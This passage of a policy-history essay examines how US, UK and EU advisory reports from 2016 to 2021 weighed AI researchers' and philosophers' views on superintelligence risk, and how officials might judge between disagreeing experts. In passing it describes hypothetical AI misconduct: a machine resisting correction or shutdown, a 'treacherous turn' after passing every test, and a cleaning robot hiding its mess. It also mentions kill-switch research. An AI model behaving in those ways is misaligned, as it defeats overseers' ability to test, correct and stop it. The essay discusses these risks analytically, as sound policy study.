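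The skeptics met little resistance on regulation, however. AAAI opposed "discipline-wide blanket laws," and Bostrom and Soares also opposed broad regulation. AAAI, Bostrom, Soares and Aguirre all wanted more safety research. The government could follow most of this advice without deciding who was right about superintelligence.

### What the consensus covered

An NSTC subcommittee wrote the October report. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee, and Lyons was its executive secretary. The NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed and endorsed the report. The report is more than 40 pages long, and about half a page discusses superintelligence.

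The passage begins with the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community," which the committee shared, that general AI would "not be achieved for at least decades." By "private-sector" the subcommittee probably meant everybody outside the federal government, since it also used the word for the workshops' hosts, which were universities and professional societies. It reported a consensus only about timing, and none that superintelligence would be safe or that preparing for it was a waste of money.

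It did, however, imply that executives and novelists were afraid of losing control and that researchers were not. It associated the fear with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders," then described "a more positive view of the future held by many researchers," in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates. Yet Bostrom had sent OSTP the names of six researchers who were concerned. The positive view is also not really an alternative to the fear, because it assumes that people have designed the systems "to operate safely and ethically," and Bostrom's question was whether they would know how to do that.

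Footnote 14 makes the claim of a consensus on timing look weaker. According to the note, expert opinion on when general AI would arrive "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now." In 2016, 2030 was only 14 years away, so at least a few experts did not think that general AI was decades off. Later, in a chapter on monitoring progress, the subcommittee reported that half of the respondents to the survey by Müller and Bostrom gave human-level AI at least even odds by 2040. In a cover letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036.

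The first three statements are compatible. If "consensus" means the opinion of most experts, a few can still expect general AI by 2030. An expert whose best guess is 2040 also expects it in 24 years, which just about counts as "decades." But the cover letter is hard to reconcile with the survey. Even its most-cited respondents, who were more cautious than the rest, typically gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. A straight line between those points gives about 28 percent by 2036. Few people would call that "very unlikely," though the true figure could be lower because the line is only a rough guide.

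Holdren and Smith had some grounds for discounting the survey. Its respondents were not a fair sample of AI researchers, and the subcommittee called the predictions "highly uncertain." At the workshops, leading researchers had told officials there was "no clear path toward General AI." Etzioni's poll, published three weeks before the report, would also have supported the letter. Still, Holdren and Smith should have written "probably" in the letter or given a range of probabilities.

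The subcommittee's own evidence was a better reason for caution. Footnote 14 gives examples only of excessive optimism, such as Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years. But two pages earlier there is an example of experts underestimating progress. On a well-known test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent, and this pace "surprised AI experts." Another footnote cites a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. If that is right, a confident forecast that something will not happen in 20 years deserves about as much suspicion as one that it will.

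The worst omission also involves Müller and Bostrom's survey. The subcommittee reported the survey's predicted dates but not its answers about danger. Those answers can be doubted, but the subcommittee called such surveys useful and had already used this one. The most-cited authors surveyed put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8 percent, which would have undermined the contrast between frightened executives and hopeful scientists.

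### Would the policies have been the same?

The committee itself concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy," because in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for the speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

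If this clever argument succeeds, officials don't have to decide whether Bostrom or Etzioni is right, and no harm is done if the skeptics are wrong. But it works only if the measures the government takes now are useful whether or not the danger is real. Any measures that are useful only if the danger is real must also be able to wait.

Many of the subcommittee's recommendations pass this test. Agencies that hire people who understand AI will regulate cars and drones better, and will be better prepared if something more dangerous comes along. Tracking the field's progress helps in both cases too, as does research on Amodei's cleaning robot. A company that sells such robots needs to stop them from hiding the mess, and the solution might help with much more capable machines. The argument was also right about regulation, at least in 2016. Even Bostrom, who believed the fears were justified, thought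 regulation was premature.

Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the safety workshop that the best way to avoid unintended results was to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each one. The subcommittee illustrated this with a photo-captioning program that had labeled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. Its developers could have caught the error by checking how the program labeled faces. But a machine that is better than people at making plans may do something that isn't on anybody's list, or pass every test and then make what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Andrew Critch of MIRI had made a similar point in his response to OSTP, writing that machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens, and that nobody should approach superintelligence that way. A government that worked only on present risks could get very good at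 testing current software and still learn little about this problem.

Some research is valuable only if fears about superintelligence are justified. Software in 2016 did not resist being switched off, so few customers would have paid for a guarantee that it never would. Bostrom wanted public money for that work. The committee mentioned research on managing longer-term challenges, but in its safety recommendation it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to develop a mature field of "AI safety engineering," without setting a sum or deadline. A companion document covered federal research spending. The same-policies argument does not help decide how much of that spending should go to controlling very capable systems, because the answer depends heavily on how likely one thinks the danger is.

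The policies differ even more over the speed of AI research. The subcommittee made a strong case for more federal funding, and quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]." Faster progress is good if superintelligence is harmless, but if it is dangerous, faster progress leaves less time to prepare. For example, if general AI is 40 years away and researchers need 30 years to learn how to control it, they have ten years to spare. If new funding brings general AI forward by 15 years and does nothing for research on control, they are five years short. A government that took the fears seriously might still want to fund AI, but it would want safety research to keep pace.

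The right policy on competition also depends on how dangerous AI could be. The subcommittee wanted the government to watch other countries' progress and wanted companies to keep officials informed about their own. It foresaw that rivalry might make laboratories more secretive. Voluntary updates are probably enough if nothing terrible can happen. But if a company could build something that nobody can control, a government would want the legal power to find out, and would have more reason to follow Soares's advice and discourage a race.

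The subcommittee also wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. This rule was easy to accept for the software of 2016, but for a superintelligence it would be the most important rule in the report, and the government would need a way to enforce it.

So the phrase "almost exactly the same policies" was too strong. The argument was sound for most of the near-term measures both sides already agreed on, but not for the amount and kind of safety research, the pace of AI development or relations between competitors. Officials could reasonably have postponed some of those decisions if general AI was 50 years away, so the argument did depend on when experts expected it to arrive.

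### Milestones and the president

The committee still accepted that "prudence dictates some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, and the report recommends that the NSTC subcommittee track progress toward general AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. At the workshops and related meetings, officials had asked researchers how anyone would know that general AI was approaching, and the researchers gave three kinds of answer.

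1. One system handles a much wider range of loosely defined tasks. An example is a robot that is as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
2. One method does work that previously required several different ones.
3. Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often "transfer learning." A program that had learned to translate English into Spanish could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

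These milestones are useful because officials could check them, unlike a claim that general AI is centuries away. But the subcommittee did not say what the government should do when somebody reached one. It also set no date for its recommendation on milestones, although it asked for a second report, on automation and employment, by the end of the year. The White House published that report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on December 20.

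President Barack Obama took much the same position in an interview with Wired that October, parts of which MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away," and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He had talked to Elon Musk and others who were concerned about superintelligence, and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. He said it might take three decades or five, "whatever the latest estimates are," or might never happen, since some people argued that the problem was much more complicated than others suggested. If the signs appeared over such a period, he said, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out."

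Obama had evidently heard both sides, and he was less certain about dates than Holdren and Smith. His plan is sensible if the warning signs come early and are easy to recognize, but like Etzioni's plan to watch for such signs, it has the weakness that they may appear too late. It also asks future generations to figure out the problem without settling whether they would start from nothing or from several decades of research funded in the meantime.

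### Did the skeptics change the report?

Grosz and Stone later wrote that the AI100 report helped to shape the OSTP workshops and the reports that followed. The published report can't have shaped the workshops, because all five took place before it came out. The subcommittee had six weeks to use it before October 12. It cited AI100 in a footnote as a source on the history of AI, and again as an example of a project that studies AI's future. It did not cite AI100 in its passage on superintelligence, and it did not repeat the panel's most skeptical claim, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. It came closest in a footnote, where it doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely "or even possible" but allowed that machines might gradually surpass people.

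Influence through people is more plausible. When Etzioni and Calo spoke in Seattle, they had been working on the AI100 text since at least February, and AAAI co-hosted a workshop and submitted a response. Footnote 14 warns against assuming that a machine that does one task well has much broader abilities. This is Brooks's argument about performance and competence, and AAAI had given OSTP a version of it in July. But the subcommittee named neither as its source, and by 2016 so many AI researchers were making the argument that officials could have picked it up almost anywhere.

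Officials may also have shared the skeptics' view already. Felten wrote that AI was confined to narrow tasks on May 3, before the first workshop and before OSTP had asked anyone for comments. He worked on technology himself and hardly needed Etzioni to tell him that AlphaGo could not cross a street. Most likely, officials began with a view close to the skeptics', and the consultation let them call it a consensus, which a president's advisers can defend much more easily than their own opinion. In Montreal in December 2018, Felten told a hall full of AI specialists to join the public debate about their technology, but also to stop assuming that they knew what was best for people, according to Axios' *AI makers get political* (2018).

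The reaction from MIRI, which worried about superintelligence, is further evidence that the skeptics did not simply win. MIRI called the report "very promising" and its policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. The institute had asked for research and no broad regulation, and the report largely matched both requests. MIRI may also have been easy to please, because few officials had ever mentioned the subject it had spent years on. Half a page from the White House that treated an intelligence explosion as possible, however doubtful, was much more attention than the subject had usually received from government.

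Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had also responded to OSTP, was less pleased. The subcommittee had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that OSTP's staff knew their comparison was too modest and had chosen it to avoid alarming the public. That is a guess about motives, and the subcommittee may have believed what it wrote. But AAAI had asked for better public communication to correct false perceptions of AI, and the Center for Data Innovation had explicitly asked the government to calm people's fears, so officials had received advice to reassure the public.

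## What were other governments told?

A committee of British MPs published a report on AI on October 12, 2016, the same day as the White House. A House of Lords committee followed in April 2018. Both committees took evidence from researchers who studied human extinction as well as from AI practitioners, so their reports offer a rough test of how much the skeptics' advice mattered. Both advised against broad regulation of AI, and neither made superintelligence the subject of a main recommendation. The skeptics' advice doesn't fully explain these outcomes, because the researchers who worried about extinction asked for rather little, and other witnesses wanted many of the same things.

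### The Commons hearing

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the government had failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The first hearing, on May 24, opened with a panel of four, according to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016). Nick Jennings represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser. Stephen Muggleton represented the AAAI, Rob Buckingham ran a robotics center at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson chaired the body that coordinated Britain's public research funders.

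Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee, quoted Musk's remark about summoning a demon and asked Jennings where AI stood. Jennings said that narrow AI was already in everyday use, but general AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away." Another MP, Graham Stringer, later asked whether there was any danger, even in the medium term, of a weapons system turning on humanity as in *Terminator*. Buckingham thought it unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time, but warned that science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said that no one in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime, because "we just do not know how to do it."

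When Stringer asked about the more distant future, Nelson replied that it was hard to predict, but that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away." This assumes that people would know how to regulate it. A few minutes earlier, Jennings had told the MPs that engineers could prove certain things about fixed software, but that nobody really knew how to do this in general for software that adapts. Nelson had agreed and called it a fundamental problem in science. The panel reassured the MPs about when dangerous machines might arrive, but much less about whether anyone could check them.

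Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, sat on the second panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against certain weapons. Blackwood asked them how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said that in several surveys the average expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of it in the 2020s. He admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did. He did not tell the MPs that most respondents to the best-known survey had attended conferences organized or hosted by Bostrom or his co-author.

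These dates are hard to reconcile with what Jennings had said, since someone aged 45 at the hearing would be 79 in 2050. Jennings was answering a question about *Terminator*, and human-level AI might arrive without behaving as it does in the film. But his reason was that nobody knew how to build such a machine, and the survey respondents were estimating when somebody would. Jennings and Cotton-Barratt appeared on separate panels, and Cotton-Barratt stressed his agreements with the earlier witnesses without mentioning this disagreement. Blackwood asked Moyes about the 10 percent figure, and Moyes replied that he had no idea about general AI because it was not his field.

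Blackwood later asked whether it was too early for research on checking what learning systems would do, or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly the second. He conceded that for most technologies it would be too early, since research gets easier once the technology exists to study. He made an exception for AI only because its effects could be so extreme. This is a better answer to Ng than Russell's asteroid analogy, because it accepts that early research is inefficient and argues that it is worth doing anyway.

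Cotton-Barratt advised the MPs to write near-term legislation that would still work if AI became much more capable, rather than try to settle the long-term questions. He suggested that a ban on machines deciding to kill might be a natural line to hold, even if crossing it looked useful in the short run, though he said he was not sure. Five months later, the White House argued that fears about superintelligence should hardly change current policy. Cotton-Barratt's advice shows one way they could change it, since a rule that suits the software of 2016 may work badly for its successors.

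Blackwood ended by saying that both panels had made clear that AI was at an early stage and nobody knew where it was going. This summary was accurate but played down the main disagreement, which the second hearing did not return to. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for June 28, the witnesses at that hearing included an education researcher, a partner at Deloitte, a machine-learning professor and an official from the government's innovation agency. Of the inquiry's 12 witnesses, only Cotton-Barratt came from an institute that studied existential risk.

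### What people wrote to the MPs

The written evidence was more evenly matched. In a joint response, AAAI and UKCRC (the UK Computing Research Committee, a panel of leading British computer scientists) said that superintelligent AI was "many decades away" and that any danger from it was certainly distant, if it existed at all. As evidence, they said that computer hardware had improved exponentially for 50 years but machine intelligence had not. They argued that the real danger was that AI was "too dumb rather than too smart," and that people who saw a program win at Go would trust other programs too much.

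The point about hardware is a good reason not to expect faster chips alone to produce superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about dates, because average progress over 50 years is a poor guide to the next 20, and image recognition had improved very quickly in the five years before the inquiry. Both dangers could also be real, since software that was too dumb in 2016 could have successors that are too capable in 2060.

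The same response contained some of the strongest language on safety that the MPs received. AAAI and UKCRC wrote that AI verification was still in its infancy, that systems which learn and plan would need new methods, and that it was critical to be able to prove and test a system's safety before deployment. They also called for Britain to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They were dismissive about superintelligence but quite worried about control, as AAAI was in its later letter to the White House.

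Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price went back to Good's 1965 paper, which tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy at 100 billion pounds, and Good supposed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain," meaning that the machine might do that much good or that much harm. The figure was not serious, but the remark about the sign is a fair summary of the dispute.

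Price also quoted an AI researcher who had recently tried to correct the impression that general AI was imminent by saying it was decades away. Price took this estimate as a reason to start preparing. He argued that no single decision could deal with the issue, since the date was unknown and the technology kept changing, so the government needed a permanent body to monitor it. He wanted this body to work under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser with an explicitly long-term focus, because short-term concerns would otherwise always displace long-term ones.

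Bostrom's institute and CSER, with two allied groups, proposed something similar in joint evidence. Their model was the commission led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which examined the ethics of in vitro fertilization in the early 1980s. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed Bostrom's institute, reported that the institute had also proposed regulatory bodies in industry and government to ensure safe development. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bostrom's advice to the White House that summer that regulation because of superintelligence would be premature, since a regulator could deal only with present-day AI.

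### What the MPs concluded

The introduction to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) said that people were still debating when general AI would arrive and whether it was possible at all. It then quoted a 2014 newspaper article by "Professor Stephen Hawking and others," which said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever." One of the others was Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, but the report named him only in a footnote, so someone who read just the main text could easily take the warning for a physicist's opinion.

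That passage omits Jennings's claim about lifetimes and Cotton-Barratt's survey dates, so readers learn that the experts disagreed, but not by how much or which of them had evidence. Still, the MPs were more open-minded than the AI100 panel, which had called superhuman robots probably impossible six weeks earlier.

The MPs' chapter on safety uses ideas from the existential-risk debate without discussing the debate itself. The MPs reported that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruption. This is one of the four research topics that Bostrom recommended to the White House, and it matters most for machines capable enough to resist. The MPs also cited the paper by Amodei and his colleagues on safety problems. They presented both the kill switch and the paper as ordinary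 engineering, alongside complaints from British roboticists that old methods of checking software did not work on systems that learn.

The MPs concluded that it was too soon for regulations covering the whole sector, but that careful scrutiny should begin at once. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The commission would draw up principles, consult the public and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression." The White House report had nothing like that phrase, which could cover anything from a rule on medical software to a halt in research.

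At the launch, Tania Mathias, the interim chair, took a calmer tone. She said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* and that its roles were still narrow (WiredGov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). The committee's criticism focused much more on the government's failure to publish a digital strategy or set up a promised council for robotics.

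The commission seems never to have been set up. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposal nine days after the report, and the government responded in January 2017. The British Academy (2017) welcomed the response's signal that ministers would draw on experts to find the best principles for governing AI. But the Lords' list of organizations responsible for AI policy, published 15 months after the response, included an AI Council, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and a Government Office for AI, and no commission.

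### "Far more mundane"

The House of Lords inquiry was much larger. Its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took oral evidence from 57 witnesses between October and December 2017 and received 223 written submissions. In the summary of its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality." It said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature."

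The committee gave little support for this judgment. In the first chapter, members said that "artificial intelligence" in their report would mean narrow AI unless they stated otherwise, since there had been "little to no progress" toward general AI. Their only source for this was a submission from Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. In the second chapter, they reported that some witnesses thought alarming stories drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate ones. They cited Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, and John Naughton, an emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology who was not an AI researcher.

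All three may have been right about the state of the technology. But someone who writes a report about narrow AI will naturally find only the risks of narrow AI. The AI100 panel's focus on cities had caused a similar problem. The evidence the Lords cited also supports "far off" much better than "not real." The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers had been public for almost a year, and its typical respondent had not ruled out a catastrophe. An accurate summary would have called the risks of present AI more mundane and the risks of future AI disputed.

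The claim of "little to no progress" was also debatable. In September 2017, eight members of the committee had visited DeepMind, which told them it aimed to develop the first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. Its staff showed them a program that had taught itself the arcade game *Breakout*. DeepMind had shown the MPs a system that learned several Atari games from experience. This was a small example of what the White House had been told to watch for, a single method doing work that used to require several. The Lords could reasonably have been unimpressed, since a program that plays arcade games is still very narrow, but they had met people who were trying to build general AI and apparently believed they could.

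The existential-risk researchers themselves gave the Lords plenty of mundane material. Simon Beard wrote the submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with help from colleagues, and according to the centre, his summary opens with the benefits that AI could bring. When committee members visited Cambridge in November 2017, three CSER researchers talked to them about "bad actors." They warned that AI would let hackers tailor attacks to far more victims, and that countries might enter an arms race. The committee's note of their talk doesn't mention superintelligence. The three were working on a project about bad actors, and they may also have thought that legislators would find that subject easier to act on.

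On this subject, the Lords did cite the institutes' work in their report. They referred to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study that CSER and Bostrom's institute had published with OpenAI and others two months earlier. They recommended that funders require AI researchers to show they had considered how others might misuse their work. So the institutes quite possibly influenced the report's treatment of crime and security, but a skeptic about superintelligence had no reason to object to that.

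At the same Cambridge meeting, Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, told the members that the real issue was machines that were incompetent or whose values did not match society's, rather than malevolent machines. The mismatch in values is close to Bostrom's problem. If a committee groups it with killer robots from films, it can set the problem aside without noticing.

The Lords did resist one request, from some researchers who wanted a more positive account of AI. These researchers feared that the public would turn against the technology as it had turned against genetically modified crops, a comparison Jennings and the AAAI had also made to the MPs. The Lords answered that the government should not promote an entirely positive view and needed to explain the risks as well. They thought AI-specific regulation was inappropriate for the time being, and proposed five ethical principles,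 more powers and money for existing regulators where needed, and a global summit on norms for AI. The government's reply, as summarized in WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, covered matters such as data sharing and liability for an AI system's mistakes.

### Advisers in Washington and Brussels

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government on defense, was blunter than the Lords. In a January 2017 report on AI, it told the Defense Department that to most computer scientists the supposed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed," and it traced the fear to general AI, which it considered a small part of the field. Nobody had good evidence for that claim about computer scientists. In the survey that Grace and colleagues had run in 2016 but not yet published, only 11 percent of machine-learning researchers said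 that Russell's version of the problem was not real. JASON still wanted research on making AI reliable and easier to verify, much as the AAAI did.

The European Commission's expert group on AI took a different approach in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. A short passage on longer-term concerns recommends assessing them regularly because they are uncertain and their effects could be so large. A footnote adds that many people consider general AI and superintelligence unrealistic. This is a fairly sensible compromise. One of the group's 52 members was Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER, and his presence may have helped, since members can object to a draft, which witnesses usually can't do. But one case is not enough to show that membership made the difference.

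### Whose requests succeeded?

Measuring the skeptics' influence properly would require comparing a government that heard only from them with a similar one that heard both sides. The White House, the MPs and the Lords all heard both sides, though in different proportions, and all three opposed broad regulation of AI. Their agreement is weak evidence of who persuaded them, because Bostrom had also opposed broad regulation.

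In the Commons inquiry, almost everybody wanted research on verifying AI, and the MPs listed verification among the issues that needed attention. Several groups also wanted a standing body, including the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and the innovation charity Nesta, which had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission." Jennings had praised the Warnock commission as a model for handling a controversial technology. The MPs recommended a commission. Requests that only one side made are more informative. Price had asked for a body with an explicitly long-term focus, and the MPs did not adopt that part. Their commission was to study "recent and potential developments," the sort of broad remit under which Price expected long-term issues to lose out.

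The researchers who worried about extinction got what other people also wanted, but not the thing that mattered mainly to them. This is some evidence that the skeptics prevailed where the two sides differed. The White House is a partial exception, and it shows that how warmly a government spoke about Hawking was a poor guide to what it would do. Its officials were more dismissive about superintelligence than the MPs were, yet they recommended tracking milestones toward general AI, which the MPs did not.

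### The UK strategy of 2021

The clearest change in official language came in Britain in September 2021, when the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" means that the system's goals differ from what people want, which is the problem Bostrom had described. The strategy also made officials responsible for coordinating the government's assessment of long-term AI safety. Three years earlier, the Lords had said that the real risks were far more mundane.

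It is not obvious who was responsible for the warning about general AI. The government's official adviser was the AI Council, and ministers were paying attention to it. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2021) noted that the council's recent Roadmap echoed the Lords' messages. But the Lords had described the council as an industry body, which makes it an unlikely source for such a warning. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes are more likely, because they had been making this argument to Parliament since 2016 and officials in London could easily meet them. That is an inference from who was making the argument, and the abilities of newer AI systems may also have impressed officials.

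The strategy mostly drew attention to the risk. It left regulation to a later white paper and continued to promote growth, so it imposed no new rules on companies trying to build general AI. But officials now had a reason to keep asking about the risk, which is roughly what Price had wanted from his standing body five years earlier.

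## Why did officials trust AI practitioners over philosophers and futurists?

Britain's 2021 strategy was late and unusual. For most of the decade, officials relied on engineers over philosophers when the two gave them different accounts of AI's future. Officials seldom wrote down why, so most of the evidence comes indirectly from whom they invited, what those people told them, and how officials later described the two sides.

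### Four reasons for trusting practitioners

Practitioners pointed out that they had built the technology. In the interview where he made the Mars remark, which Splinter preserves, Ng spoke "for those of us shipping AI technology," and the reporter described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies." In the article about his poll, Etzioni promised the opinion of "the people who should really know." The blogger Scott Alexander collected more examples in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), including a claim in Popular Science that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, "now or in the future." Officials could also confirm a professorship or a job at Google quickly, without knowing anything about AI.

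Practitioners also reached officials through universities and a learned society, AAAI. AAAI co-hosted a White House workshop and had a representative on the first panel the MPs heard, and universities co-hosted other workshops. People who worried about extinction had no learned society, only a few small institutes. GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each in 2015. These institutes could still reach officials, since Bostrom's belonged to Oxford and one of its researchers testified on the same day as AAAI's witness. But officials probably saw AAAI as representing a whole field and Bostrom's institute as one research group.

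The best-known people worried about superintelligence were not AI researchers. Alexander quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who said Musk, Hawking and Gates had done no substantial work on AI that he knew of, and asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. AAAI made a similar point to the White House. This reason has better evidence than the others because officials made the same distinction in their own documents. The White House report linked the fear of losing control of AI to science fiction and industry leaders, and a more hopeful view to researchers. The MPs named Hawking in their main text but mentioned Russell, an AI researcher, only in a footnote.

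Finally, earlier forecasts of thinking machines had failed, including Herbert Simon's prediction about chess, which the White House cited. These failures were a good reason to doubt anyone who said that general AI was near, and so supported the skeptics on timing, but they were a poor reason to trust practitioners over philosophers. Simon was one of the founders of AI, and the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, expected significant progress from one summer's work, while Hubert Dreyfus, one of the most prominent early doubters, was a philosopher.

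*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined both Dartmouth and Dreyfus. A reader of Armstrong's announcement of the paper objected that Dreyfus was picked because he turned out to be somewhat right. Another reader correctly answered that Dartmouth is also famous and was very wrong, but a handful of famous cases is not a fair sample of either profession. Donald Michie's poll of about 1972 covered far more people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, whereas the failures people remembered came from a few prominent optimists.

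### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman had described the officials' difficulty 15 years earlier. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how novices who cannot judge a subject themselves can reasonably believe one expert over another. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called such trust blind. Goldman thought that novices could do better by looking at five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
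2. whether other experts agree
3. credentials, and what people able to judge the experts think of them
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

An official in 2016 could have applied all five.

Goldman calls an expert's statement esoteric if a novice can't check it and exoteric if a novice can. Ng's claim that current methods did not lead to human-level AI was esoteric. Bostrom's claim that a machine may satisfy a badly written goal in a harmful way was much less so, and the cleaning robot that covers its own eyes gave officials an example they could understand. A novice who can't check any of the premises can still watch how the experts answer each other. If one side regularly rebuts the other's points and the other never does, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first side knows more.

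AAAI named Bostrom's book in its response to the White House but did not rebut his argument that a capable machine would resist correction. Bostrom answered the charge that work on the problem was premature by listing research that people could start at once. An official comparing how well each side answered the other would have favored Bostrom on danger but neither side on dates, because Bostrom also thought general AI might be decades away. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth speaker can seem better informed than he is, so the official should also have made some allowance for philosophers' practice at arguing.

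Some philosophers would advise officials against trying to judge the risk themselves. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, settling the issue oneself is an extremely unpromising way to choose between experts, because their training gives them such an advantage. This argument is strong for chemistry but weaker for superintelligence, because nobody's training had included work with a superintelligent system.

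**Agreement.** Most people assume that ten experts are better evidence than one. Goldman shows that this depends on how the ten reached their opinions. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both endorse a hypothesis H. Their agreement multiplies the odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X endorses H if H is true, and P(Y | X, H) is the probability that Y also endorses H if H is true and X has endorsed it. If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's endorsement adds no evidence for H.

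For example, suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence is far off. A researcher would endorse that claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. One endorsement doubles the odds and raises the official's estimate to about 67 percent. Three researchers who reached the same opinion separately would multiply the odds by eight and raise the estimate to about 89 percent. If the second and third were repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 67 percent.

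AI researchers' opinions were only partly independent of each other. They read the same journals and the same interviews with Ng, but many also had independent evidence from watching their own programs fail. Their widespread agreement that human-level AI was decades away therefore deserved real weight. There was hardly any agreement to count on danger, because few people had asked them about it. The people who worried about the risk were not independent of each other either. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, and Russell sat on the advisory boards of both, so an official who received a submission from each had not received two separate opinions.

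Official reports could also make one opinion look like two. Etzioni spoke at the first White House workshop, and in November 2016, replying to Dafoe and Russell, he wrote that the White House report had allayed some of the concern about AI. Anyone who later cited Etzioni and the White House as separate authorities would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies Goldman's general principle that an opinion adds nothing if it depends on another expert's. His objection has some merit, because a follower who chose a leader carefully gives some evidence that the leader is good. But the official would still need to know how the follower chose.

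Credentials clearly favored Ng, Brooks and Etzioni over Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, but not over Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because the people who award it are confirming that the holder has mastered the field's methods and its accepted facts. AAAI elects its fellows for contributions to AI and does not test their ability to predict what AI will be like in 2060. But credentials are by far the easiest of the five tests to check, so they probably explain officials' choices better than the other four do.

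Experts on both sides had an interest in whether AI was considered dangerous. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Ng worked for Baidu, LeCun worked for Facebook, and Brooks sold robots. All of them could lose if governments restricted AI, and academic researchers had funding to protect. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI's risks, and MIRI would have had little to do if there were none. When both experts have an interest, Goldman lets the novice consider only the difference between their interests. The companies had far more money at stake, but the institutes' work depended more completely on AI being a risk.

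DeepMind's founders worried about the risks of AI even though they had a business to protect. When Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. People who warn about their own product are usually more believable than people who praise it. But a warning that a product could become too powerful is also a sort of advertisement, so officials could not be sure whether to believe it.

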